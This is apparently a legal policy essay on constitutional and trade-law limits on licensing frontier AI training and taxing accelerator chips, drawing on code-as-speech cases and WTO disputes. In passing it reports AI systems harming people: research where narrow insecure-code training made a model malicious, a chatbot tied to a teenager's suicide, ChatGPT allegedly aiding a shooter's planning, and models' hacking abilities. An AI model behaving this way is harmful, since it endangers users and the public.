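As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, the program text that a programmer writes. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license to publish either, though it later dropped the claim about the paper. Posting the code online counted as an export if foreigners could reach it. Bernstein sued, and the Commerce Department took over the licensing while the case was pending.

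Bernstein won by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. She held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint and gave officials far too much freedom. The Commerce Department could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. It had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could not go to court.

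The government argued that code is different from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not let the government license speech. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was mainly a tool and wrote that most people who want it have no interest in reading it.

The facts were unusually good for Bernstein, whose code filled fewer than four printed pages and lacked a component it needed to encrypt anything. By contrast, a file of model weights (the trained parameters) is ready to run, and printing a trillion weights at 500 to a page would take two billion pages. Fletcher also expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, because the parties had given the court no evidence that cryptographers used it to express ideas.

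The ruling no longer binds any court. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules a few months later, and the rehearing never took place.

### Regulating what code does

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but said he would need a license for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said judges should consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it, and sent the case back to the lower court to apply the amended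 export rules.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, later upheld a restriction on code in *Universal v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's website offered DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs, and a federal law banned distributing such tools. The court accepted that code can be speech even in ones and zeros, since a novel written that way would still be a novel. But it compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan written on it, because Congress had banned the program for what it did to a DVD. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban.

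In February 2026 another appeals court made it harder to bring a First Amendment claim over code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. A judge has to look at the type of code, who is communicating with whom, how people use it, and what it conveys, if anything. The company lost because it had mostly asserted that its files had scientific and artistic value and had turned down a chance to add details.

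Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there is further evidence of expression. If the Court takes the case, its answer could matter more to AI developers than the encryption cases do.

### What Mark and Scher get wrong about Bernstein

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the model's weights. Engineers write algorithms in languages such as Python, read one another's code and discuss it. People don't discuss a trillion weights one by one, and the weights are instructions for a machine rather than a person.

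Mark and Scher's argument about weights relies on a misreading of *Bernstein*. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit found unprotected, but the court expressly left open whether object code is protected. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit noted that experienced programmers often read object code, which weighs toward protection. Mark and Scher also say that the government withdrew *Bernstein* before the Supreme Court could consider it, when in fact the Ninth Circuit withdrew its own opinion.

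Their conclusion may still be right. *Defense Distributed*, which came out five months after their paper, supports it much better than *Bernstein* does. Most people who download weights want to run the model. But some researchers publish weights so others can examine how a model works, and a developer with good evidence of this would have a stronger case than Defense Distributed had.

I's also unclear that the status of the weights should decide the matter.

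A government could silence a newspaper by rationing ink and paper, even though neither is speech. A license covers an activity, so a court would have to ask what that activity contributes to someone's speech. Buying chips, training a model, publishing its weights and answering users' questions raise quite different speech claims.

### Buying compute

A developer's best argument about chips is that it needs them to make a model, just as a newspaper needs ink to print. The Supreme Court has also treated limits on spending for political speech as limits on speech.

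But accelerators have many uses, and speakers have to follow ordinary business laws. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), a New York prosecutor sued to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that closing the store would not call for First Amendment scrutiny. A license to buy 30,000 accelerators also resembles a building permit, which a newspaper needs for a new printing plant like anyone else. If the rule treated a weather service and an AI laboratory alike, a court would probably ask only whether it was rational. A court would examine the license much more closely if only chatbot developers needed one.

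### Training a model

The specimen license covers training, where the developer has a more serious argument. The developer's staff choose the texts a model learns from, decide what the model should refuse to do and shape its manner. Anthropic publishes a long statement of the values it wants its models to have. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms remove and rank posts, the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in expression when it curates other people's posts by its own standards. A developer could argue that it does something similar when it chooses training data. It could add that a government able to license the making of a model would never need to censor the model's answers.

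The government would reply that nobody communicates with anyone during a training run. The developer might quote *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court wrote that creating information is speech, but the Third Circuit treats that remark as unnecessary to the decision. *Moody* is limited too, because the majority did not decide whether a feed is expressive if its algorithm only responds to users' behavior. Justice Barrett wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

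Lower courts disagree about how far *Moody* goes. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies on the grounds that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it. The article strongly criticizes the ruling. A developer in that judge's court would have trouble arguing that its training choices were editorial.

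A court seems most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny, because the threshold of 10^26 operations applies whatever opinions the model will express. If it finds no speech at all, it would apply the least demanding test. A cautious judge could assume, without deciding, that the First Amendment applies, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The justices unanimously upheld, under intermediate scrutiny, a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, because China might exploit data on 170 million American users. They accepted Congress's prediction of a danger that had not yet materialized, and that precedent would help the government defend an AI license.

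*TikTok* is still an imperfect precedent, since the Court called its decision narrow and stressed a foreign adversary's control over the app, while most developers that the specimen license would affect are American. The government would also need to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", as the Sixth Circuit said in *Junger*. The hacking abilities of the 2026 models are much better evidence than Congress had a few years ago.

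The compute threshold only loosely matches the danger the license is meant to address. It would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026 and could cover a harmless weather model. Intermediate scrutiny allows a rough fit, so the license would probably survive. Under strict scrutiny, that mismatch might defeat it.

### Publishing weights

A developer that posts its weights online has a better speech claim than one that trains a model in private, because it is sharing the weights with the public. Researchers study them, modify them and publish what they learn. Under *Corley*, it does not matter that few people can read the weights.

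The government's best reply comes from the same decision, *Universal v. Corley*, where the court stressed that anyone could copy DeCSS around the world almost instantly and that each recipient would have a working tool. The same is true of published model weights, and a developer cannot recall them after a dangerous use comes to light. This gives the government a reason to act before publication, although prior restraints are normally the hardest speech restrictions to justify.

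Courts in New York or Ohio would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a license for releasing weights. A court in New Jersey might find no speech to protect unless the developer proved an expressive use. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, has had no binding appellate ruling since *Bernstein* was withdrawn. The specimen license does not cover release. If Congress extended it to release, the agency would be licensing publication, and the procedural rules for speech licenses would be much more likely to apply.

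### Answering users' questions

Chatbot answers look most like ordinary speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, thinks this matters little because the Constitution also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the Post Office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not those of the foreign governments sending the mail. Volokh adds that readers also have a right to read dead authors.

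Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. A developer builds a model that can produce almost any output, and usually does not know what it will produce next. Salib argues that the output is therefore not the developer's message, and that the model has no rights of its own. Foreign propagandists and dead authors, by contrast, were people who meant something by their words. Mark and Scher similarly argue that a falling tree makes a sound people hear but is not speaking to them. They still expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to write, because then the person is the speaker.

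Volokh has the better argument when the government restricts an answer because it dislikes the content. If Congress barred chatbots from criticizing the president, hardly any judge would uphold the law on the ground that a machine wrote the criticism. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends protection for AI output on similar grounds, since the alternative is to let the government decide which answers people may get.

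Salib's view is more persuasive when the output carries out an action. The Second Circuit considered a similar case in 2000, involving a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to obey it "with no second-guessing", and the court let the government require the sellers to register as trading advisers. When an AI agent writes and runs code to break into a bank's computers, even less human judgment comes between the words and the result.

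Courts will therefore probably not give one answer for all AI output. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made much the same prediction at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy event (2026). She said that some of what developers do is expressive, and she rejected both extremes.

The rulings so far are few and preliminary. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a suit by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge was not ready to call the chatbot's output speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before an appeals court could rule. Later that year a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive election content made with AI. That case was easier because people had used AI to make political videos and the state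 objected to what the videos said.

Two suits from 2026 may clarify the law. xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. A July post on Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* page condemns the technology but calls the ban far too broad. In Florida, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the university shooting that killed her husband, and she disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

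A license to serve a model's outputs would face strict scrutiny if officials refused it because of the opinions the model expressed or the subjects it discussed, but less demanding review if they tested only for actions such as hacking. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was closer to an output license than to a training license, since it restricted who could use finished models. The specimen license could prevent a model from ever giving answers, though it does not regulate them directly. A judge who accepted Volokh's argument would count that as a burden on listeners, even though they could still consult every model below the threshold.

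### What a speech license must include

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Baltimore theater manager who had shown a film in 1962 without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have approved the film. The censors had no firm deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed with them had to sue and then wait for the courts. The Court required a decision within a brief, fixed period and a prompt ruling by a judge. It also required the censor to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected.

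The Court has since relaxed some of these demands. In 1990 three justices thought that a city licensing adult businesses could leave it to rejected applicants to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system for large events in a park did not need the *Freedman* procedures, because the permits did not depend on what people said there. Mark and Scher cite *Thomas* for the view that a content-neutral licensing scheme needs no procedural safeguards. They are mostly right, but the Court still required clear standards that a judge could enforce.

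Courts might exempt a compute-based training license from the procedural safeguards required for licensing speech, as they have exempted park permits. Congress would be unwise to count on this, since it could write the safeguards into the law in a few sentences.

| Safeguard | Export rules in *Bernstein* | Possible terms for a training license |
|---|---|---|
| Clear grounds | Any conflict with national security or foreign policy | A substantial risk of listed harms, never a model's opinions |
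| Deadline | 90 days, but none after referral to the president | 60 days, after which the run may start unless the agency has sued |
| Court review | None | A ruling within 30 days of the agency's suit |
| Burden of proof | Not tested, because no court could review a refusal | The agency must prove the risk |

The first safeguard is stricter than the nondelegation doctrine. The "public interest" standard for radio licenses satisfies that doctrine, but in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks on nearly the same ground, because a mayor could use such a vague standard to hide a dislike of the newspaper. An AI act could therefore satisfy the nondelegation doctrine and still give its agency too little guidance under the First Amendment.

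The deadline would change the specimen license the most. The license as written bars a large run from starting until the agency acts. A court that treated training as speech would almost certainly reject such an open-ended delay. Under the terms in the table, the agency could stop a run for at most 90 days without a judge's approval. Keeping 30,000 chips idle for that long would cost about $130 million at $2 per chip-hour, although a sensible developer would apply early and use the chips for something else while waiting.

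These terms would weaken the license as a safety measure. The agency would have to find the danger and persuade a judge of it on a tight schedule, perhaps with classified evidence. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to submit test results and training plans with their applications, and by starting the 60 days only when an application was complete. The act would need to define "complete", or the agency could delay the deadline by asking for more information, as the FDA did with thalidomide.

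### Tests that judge what a model says

An agency usually has to prompt a model to find out whether it is dangerous. If the agency denies a license because the model gives instructions for making a biological weapon, the developer can argue that the denial was based on the content of a text. Mark and Scher think a court might agree and apply strict scrutiny.

Mark and Scher believe the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even when the help was training in peaceful ways to resolve disputes, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. They expect the comparison to work for biological weapons but worry that some judges would find the loss of human control over AI too abstract.

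A harder problem is that safety training can change a model in unintended ways. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations, and other studies that found safety training can increase political bias. A developer could argue that the agency's tests had forced it to change its model's political answers. The government would have a good response if the agency set only a safety target and left the method to the developer. That response would fail if officials started to ask for particular answers on political topics.

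Limits on publishing AI research, such as a license condition that the developer keep its training methods secret, would be even harder to defend. Mark and Scher call a secrecy rule for research a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by proving direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 the government convinced a trial judge that it had met that standard, and the judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. An AI agency would have a weaker case in most instances, because a paper on more efficient training is much less directly tied to a catastrophe than a bomb design is. Congress should keep any secrecy rule separate from the license, so that a court could strike down the rule and leave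 the licensing system in place.

### Is a tax on chips a tax on speech?

The specimen excise has none of these licensing problems, since nobody needs permission to buy a chip. It could still violate the First Amendment if it worked as a special tax on speakers.

*Minneapolis Star* is the most worrying precedent. Minnesota taxed paper and ink but exempted the first $100,000 worth each publication used in a year. In 1974 only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed the tax, and the Star Tribune paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected. The Supreme Court did not accuse Minnesota of trying to punish anyone. Justice O'Connor reasoned that a legislature will hesitate to raise a tax that falls on all its constituents, but has no such reason to hold back when the tax falls on a few publishers.

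Arkansas charged sales tax on general-interest magazines but not on religious, professional, trade or sports magazines. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down the tax as applied to a general-interest magazine because officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it was taxable.

In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Supreme Court let Arkansas extend its general sales tax to cable television while leaving newspapers and magazines exempt. The Court upheld the tax on cable because it applied to a wide range of goods and services, reached about 100 cable systems and did not depend on what they broadcast. The Court held that a state can tax speakers differently unless the difference threatens to suppress particular ideas.

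The specimen excise falls between Minnesota's tax and the one in *Leathers*. It is a special tax on one kind of product, not part of a general sales tax. The burden might also be very concentrated. If five AI companies bought 700,000 of the million accelerators sold in a year, they would bear up to 70% of the tax ($5.25 billion of $7.5 billion), close to the Star Tribune's 68%.

But Minnesota's tax applied only to publications, and its exemption excluded nearly all of them. The excise has no exemption, so a weather service, a carmaker and a hospital pay the same $7,500 a chip as an AI laboratory. A few companies pay most of the tax only because they buy most of the chips. The chip makers and importers who legally owe it are not speakers in any relevant sense. A court would probably treat the excise as an ordinary business tax and ask only whether it was rational.

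A challenger's best response would be that accelerators are becoming to AI what paper and ink are to newspapers. If nearly all of them ended up running chatbots, the other buyers would offer little of the political protection O'Connor had in mind. Congress could respond by taxing a wider class of powerful processors, including those in ordinary servers and gaming computers, but more people would oppose a broader tax.

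Exemptions pose a greater legal risk than the tax rate. Suppose Congress exempted each buyer's first 10,000 chips a year to help small companies. A university that bought 9,000 would owe nothing, while a laboratory that bought 100,000 would owe $675 million. That would closely resemble Minnesota's $100,000 exemption, especially if only a handful of AI companies paid the tax. A lower rate for chips that trained "scientific" models would repeat Arkansas's mistake with magazines, because the IRS would have to examine what a model was about. A refund for exported chips would be safe because it depends on where the chip goes, not on what anyone says with it.

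The flat excise is also safer than Representative Casar's proposed tax on tokens, which would come much closer to taxing speech. Chips can be used to forecast storms or steer cars, but the tokens a chatbot produces are often the words its users read.

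## The Superfund petroleum tax: import levies and equal treatment under trade law

The United States imports most of its accelerators, so even a flat chip excise would fall largely on foreign goods. Trade treaties limit how a country can tax those goods. The central treaty is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, whose rules the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. An American court would not strike down a chip tax for breaching GATT, but other countries could retaliate. The closest precedent is a 1987 case in which a GATT panel ruled against an American oil tax.

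### A difference of 3.5 cents a barrel

The Superfund program pays to clean up hazardous waste sites. When Congress renewed it in 1986, it raised the excise tax on petroleum from 0.79 cents a barrel for both domestic and imported oil to 8.2 cents for domestic crude and 11.7 cents for imported petroleum. Canada, Mexico and the European Economic Community complained, and a three-member panel heard the case.

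The United States admitted that imports were taxed more but argued that the difference was too small to matter. Oil prices were moving by about 30 cents a barrel on an average trading day, and the United States expected the extra 3.5 cents to reduce demand by about 900 barrels a day, out of 16.4 million. Canada replied that, at 4.8 million imported barrels a day, the difference came to more than $61 million a year.

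In *United States – Taxes on Petroleum and Certain Imported Substances* (1987), the panel ruled against the United States without deciding whether the tax had affected trade. Article III:2 of GATT forbids internal taxes on imports "in excess of" those on like domestic products, a rule known as national treatment. The panel read this rule as protecting the conditions of competition, not the volume of trade. It noted that a high excise applied equally to imported and domestic products can hurt foreign sellers more than a tiny discriminatory tax, even though only the discriminatory tax breaks the rule.

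A 25% excise on every accelerator therefore complies with Article III:2, while an extra dollar on each Taiwanese chip would breach it.

### A matching tax on imported chemicals

The Superfund act also taxed basic chemicals such as benzene, mostly at no more than $4.87 a ton. An American company that made styrene, a plastics ingredient, from taxed benzene had higher costs than a foreign company that used untaxed benzene. Congress therefore taxed imported styrene and dozens of other substances starting in 1989. The importer would owe the tax that would have applied to the ingredients in the United States.

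Article II:2(a) of GATT allows a charge on an import that is equivalent to an internal tax on the like domestic product, or on an ingredient of the import. Trade lawyers call this a border tax adjustment. A country can adjust for a tax on products, such as an excise or a sales tax, but not for a payroll tax. The Europeans objected that the Superfund chemical tax funded the cleanup of pollution in America, which foreign factories had not caused. The panel considered the tax's purpose irrelevant. Congress could therefore say that it wanted a chip excise to slow AI and still collect the tax from importers.

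The panel had concerns about one part of the chemical tax, under which an importer who failed to report a product's ingredients would owe 5% of the product's value. GATT's drafters had explained the rule with the example of perfume. A country that taxes alcohol can tax imported perfume on the alcohol in it, but not on the value of the perfume. The panel let the provision stand because the Treasury could replace the 5% charge with a tax estimated from the usual way of making the product.

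### Which chips are alike

Japan used to tax shochu, a local spirit, less than vodka, whisky and other spirits. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages* (1996), the WTO's Appellate Body explained that Article III:2 contains two tests.

If an imported product and a domestic one are "like", as vodka and shochu were, a country may not tax the import more than the domestic product. In the Appellate Body's words, "Even the smallest amount of 'excess' is too much." It said panels should define likeness narrowly for this purpose, based on the products' physical properties, uses and customs classification, and on consumers' habits.

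Shochu and whisky are less similar but still compete. For competing products, a complaining country has to show that the tax difference is more than trivial and protects domestic producers. A panel looks at how the tax works, so the country does not have to prove that legislators wanted protection.

An Nvidia accelerator made in Arizona and the same model made in Taiwan are clearly like products. Google's accelerators do much the same work as Nvidia's but need different software, so a panel might decide that they compete with Nvidia's but are not like products.

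The test for competing products matters most when a tax looks neutral. Suppose Congress put a 25% tax only on accelerators that can exceed 10^15 operations per second. If all of those came from Taiwan, while American plants made slower chips that companies linked together in larger numbers, the tax would fall only on the foreign chips. The United States would probably lose a trade dispute if buyers treated the two as substitutes, even if Congress had chosen the cutoff for safety reasons. The specimen excise is less exposed to such a challenge because it taxes accelerators of every speed.

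### The zero ceiling on chip tariffs

GATT lets countries protect their industries with tariffs, but only up to a ceiling each country has promised for each product. The American ceiling for most chips and computers is zero under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) objects that countries that never joined the agreement get its benefits too. The Commerce Department said in January that most high-tech exports from Taiwan already entered without tariffs, according to TechRound.

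The ceiling limits customs duties, not internal taxes, so the legality of a 25% charge at the port depends on whether American-made chips owe the same tax. If they do, the charge is part of an internal tax, even though customs officers collect it. If only imports owe it, it is a customs duty subject to the ceiling, even if the law calls it an excise.

### Three designs for a chip tax

**One rate for American and imported chips.** The specimen excise taxes both at the same rate and should comply with trade law, provided the other details also match. If the IRS taxed American manufacturers on a factory price of $20,000 and importers on a resale price of $30,000, a 25% tax would be $5,000 on the American chip and $7,500 on the imported one. Payment dates must match too. In 2000 a WTO panel ruled against Argentina for making importers pay some taxes in advance, because they lost the interest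 they could have earned on the money. At 5% interest, paying $7,500 three months early costs about $94, and trade law has no exception for small differences in tax between like products. Congress can avoid both problems by using the same price rules and payment schedule for everyone. It can also exempt exported chips, since GATT does not treat this kind of exemption as an export subsidy.

A tax on imports alone fails under whichever rule a panel applies. The 25% rate exceeds the ceiling of zero if the panel treats the tax as a tariff, and "like" American chips go untaxed if the panel treats it as an internal tax. The January tariff on advanced chips has the same defect. Removing its data center exemption would help the government in an American court but would not fix that defect.

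A single tax rate with credits for companies that build American factories still taxes some imports more heavily than identical American-made chips. Suppose the tax is $7,500 a chip and the credit is $5,000. A company with an Arizona plant owes $2,500 on each chip it makes there. Every American-made chip qualifies for the credit because its maker has an American plant, but the tax on an identical import from a company without one is the full $7,500.

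The United States would struggle to defend a chip tax that favored domestic producers, because it challenged a similar policy in 2004. China charged a 17% value-added tax on chips but gave its own producers refunds that cut their rate to as low as 3%. The United States filed the first WTO case by any member against China, and China agreed within four months to end the refunds, according to the U.S. Trade Representative's release *U.S. and China Resolve WTO Dispute Regarding China's Tax on Semiconductors* (2004).

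Congress could extend the credit to the imports of any company with an American plant, but other companies' imports would still be taxed more than American chips. The extension would also invite a complaint under Article I, the most-favored-nation rule, which requires a country to give like goods from every WTO member the best treatment it gives any of them. In 2000 Canada lost a case under that rule because it let certain carmakers, many of them with Canadian plants, import cars duty-free, and in practice the benefit went mainly to cars from a few countries.

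Cash grants to domestic producers are safer than tax breaks because Article III:8(b) lets a government pay subsidies to domestic producers alone, even from the proceeds of a tax that imports also bear. Congress could collect $7.5 billion on a million chips and pay $2 billion of it to American chip plants, but it could not cut those plants' tax by $2 billion instead. In 1992 a GATT panel ruled against the United States for charging small American brewers a lower beer tax. Another country could still challenge the grants under the WTO's subsidy rules if they harmed its industry, but the tax itself would be lawful.

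| Design | Equal-tax rule | Tariff ceiling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on all accelerators | Satisfied if price rules and payment dates match | Not relevant | Lawful |
| 25% on imports alone | Breached if the charge is an internal tax | Breached if it is a tariff | Unlawful without a defense |
| 25% on all, with credits for American factories | Breached | Not relevant | Unlawful without a defense |
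| 25% on all, with grants to American factories | Satisfied | Not relevant | Lawful tax, possible subsidy dispute |

### Chips inside servers

Many accelerators arrive installed in servers. CCIA reports that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. If the excise covered only loose chips, companies could avoid it by having their servers assembled in Mexico, and American assembly plants would lose business.

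The perfume example shows how to tax those chips. Suppose an imported server worth $400,000 contains eight accelerators worth $30,000 each. The chips are worth $240,000 in total, so a 25% excise on them is $60,000. An American company that bought eight taxed chips and built the same server at home would bear the same $60,000. A 25% charge on the whole imported server would be $100,000, which is $40,000 more than the tax on the domestic one.

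The IRS would need to know the price of the chips in each imported server, and some importers won't know it or won't provide it. Charging those importers by default on the server's full value would repeat the Superfund mistake. The agency could instead publish an estimate for each common server model, such as eight chips at $30,000 each, and let importers pay less if they prove a lower price.

Congress also has to decide which products to cover. The 1986 act added a substance to the list if taxed chemicals made up more than half the weight, or sometimes the value, of its materials. Congress lowered the cutoff to 20% when it revived the tax in 2021. Under a similar rule based on value, the server above qualifies at 60%, but a $200,000 medical scanner with one accelerator does not. Leaving the scanner out would be lawful, because the GATT panel confirmed that a country can tax imports less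 than its own goods. But a 50% cutoff would tempt companies to put chips into more expensive equipment.

### AI safety as a defense

A country that breaches one of these rules can still win if an exception applies. Article XX covers measures that protect human life or health, or conserve exhaustible natural resources, as long as they do not discriminate unjustifiably. Preventing AI-assisted biological attacks would fit the first purpose well enough, but the United States would have difficulty explaining why the tax should apply only to foreign chips.

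The United States had a similar problem in *United States – Standards for Reformulated and Conventional Gasoline* (1996). Its clean-air rules measured American refiners against their own past gasoline, but held many importers to a fixed standard. The Appellate Body accepted clean air as a legitimate goal but rejected the unequal treatment. An import-only chip tax would be even harder to justify under the exception, since American-made chips pose the same danger, while an excise that applies equally to imported and American-made chips does not need the exception.

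### National security and the steel tariffs

Article XXI is more promising for the government. It lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including trade in goods that supply a military and "war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States relied on Article XXI to defend the tariffs Trump imposed under Section 232 in 2018, which were 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum. In December 2022 a WTO panel ruled for China, finding that the tariffs exceeded American ceilings and that exemptions for countries such as Australia and South Korea broke the most-favored-nation rule. The United States had cited a worldwide glut of steel, which the panel did not accept as an emergency in international relations.

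A chip tariff might do better. IELP Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022) asks how the case would have gone if the United States had named a different emergency. For chips, the United States could cite the danger of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In 2019 a panel accepted that Russia's conflict with Ukraine was an emergency and upheld Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory, but it still asked whether the limits were a plausible response. A tariff on all foreign chips might pass this test because it would encourage companies to build plants outside Taiwan. The January tariff has a weaker case because it exempts the largest American data centers and lets chips continue to China once the tariff is paid.

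The government could also argue that accelerators supply the military, but *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that countries have relied only on the emergency clause. A panel would therefore have little guidance on chips used mostly by civilians and only sometimes by the military.

All this assumes that a panel may examine a security claim. USTR (2022) rejected the steel rulings the day they came out, said that WTO panels have no authority to review national security decisions, and announced that the tariffs would stay. Switzerland, one of the winning complainants, replied that countries have broad discretion but must meet minimum requirements that a panel can check (Blenkinsop, *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*).

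The Swiss position fits the text better. The words "which it considers" give a government latitude over what is necessary, but the list of situations would limit nothing if a government could also decide for itself whether one existed. In March 2026 the United States proposed an official interpretation under which a panel would only record that a country had invoked Article XXI. Adopting it would require the votes of three-fourths of the WTO's members.

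According to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), the Biden administration offered in return, in its 2024 plan, to let a country hurt by a security measure seek trade compensation without proving a breach. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this.

### What a breach costs

An American company cannot avoid a tax by arguing that it breaches GATT. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it provided that they have no effect where they conflict with federal law, and it barred private parties from suing over such a conflict. At most, a judge can use the agreements to interpret an unclear statute, because American courts have tried since 1804 to avoid readings that violate international law. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that it was not bound even by a WTO ruling against the United States.

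GATT's council adopted the panel's report on the Superfund tax in June 1987, which made it an official ruling, but importers kept paying 11.7 cents. By December the Europeans were threatening retaliation, according to SUNS (1987), a trade news service. In September 1988 the United States offered to negotiate compensation because the administration had failed to persuade Congress to amend the tax. The Europeans wanted to withdraw trade benefits worth about $7.5 million (SUNS, 1988). Congress set a common rate of 9.7 cents for imported and domestic oil in late 1989, two and a half years after the ruling.

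Today a losing government can delay much longer. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments. It blocked them for the 102nd time on November 24, 2026, rejecting a proposal from 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A country that loses before a panel can appeal to this empty body, and the ruling then has no official force. The United States appealed the steel rulings this way in early 2023, which put the disputes on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

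Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

Retaliation remains possible without a final ruling. Since 2021, European Union law has allowed the bloc to retaliate when a country that lost before a panel blocks the case with an appeal. In 2018, China put tariffs on American pork, wine and other goods within days of the steel tariffs, without waiting for a panel. A WTO panel ruled against those tariffs too, in *China – Additional Duties on Certain Products from the United States* (2023), and China appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

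The WTO limits authorized retaliation to the value of the trade lost. At the rate Hsiao reported for early 2026, the United States imports about $286 billion of computer processing units a year. If an unlawful tax cut those imports by 10%, the affected countries could together claim up to $28.6 billion a year. Taiwan and Mexico would have some of the largest claims, but both depend heavily on American trade, and Taiwan on American military support. Actual retaliation would probably be far smaller, and more likely to come from China or Europe.

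### American trade policy in late 2026

The Trump administration has largely stopped treating the WTO's rules as binding on its tariffs. In December 2025 it told other members that it no longer supported the most-favored-nation principle in its current form. A letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025) responded that Congress had written such principles into American law and that a trade office paper could not change this. In October 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer again criticized the principle, arguing that it creates free riders and would make the United States treat Britain and China alike (IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO*, 2026). Later that month, the WTO's General Council met for two days without deciding on any reforms, according to Law360.

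The United States now sets many of its tariffs through separate deals, and the chip terms are preferential. The European Union's 2025 deal caps Section 232 tariffs on its chips at 15%. Under the January agreement with Taiwan, a company building an American plant can import up to 2.5 times its planned American capacity duty-free, and 1.5 times once the plant opens, according to Focus Taiwan. A company able to make 100,000 chips a year in the United States could then import 150,000 duty-free. During construction, imports above the allowance would get a reduced rate, the U.S. Commerce Department says. If companies from other countries do not get the same terms, the Taiwan deal has the same legal problem as the steel exemptions.

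On November 25, the administration proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners over excess industrial capacity, with a hearing on January 25. Rates for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the European Union and Switzerland would not exceed 15%, while China's could reach 40% if its trade truce with Washington failed (Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production*, 2026). According to the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, the proposal excludes semiconductors, which fall under Section 232, and IT equipment (안, 2026). CCIA had feared the tariffs would cover servers.

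These deals give Congress another reason to tax imported and domestic chips equally. A 25% charge on European chips alone would break the 15% cap, but a 25% excise on all chips would not, because it is an internal tax rather than a tariff. European officials might still complain that it defeated the purpose of the deal. A future administration might also take the WTO more seriously, and an excise that already complied with its rules would not need to change.

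### Training licenses and trade in services

The specimen license raises fewer trade problems because it does not tax or restrict goods. The WTO's separate agreement on services could apply if a foreign company trained models in the United States for its customers. In that case, Congress should hold foreign and American developers to the same standards, as the specimen license does.

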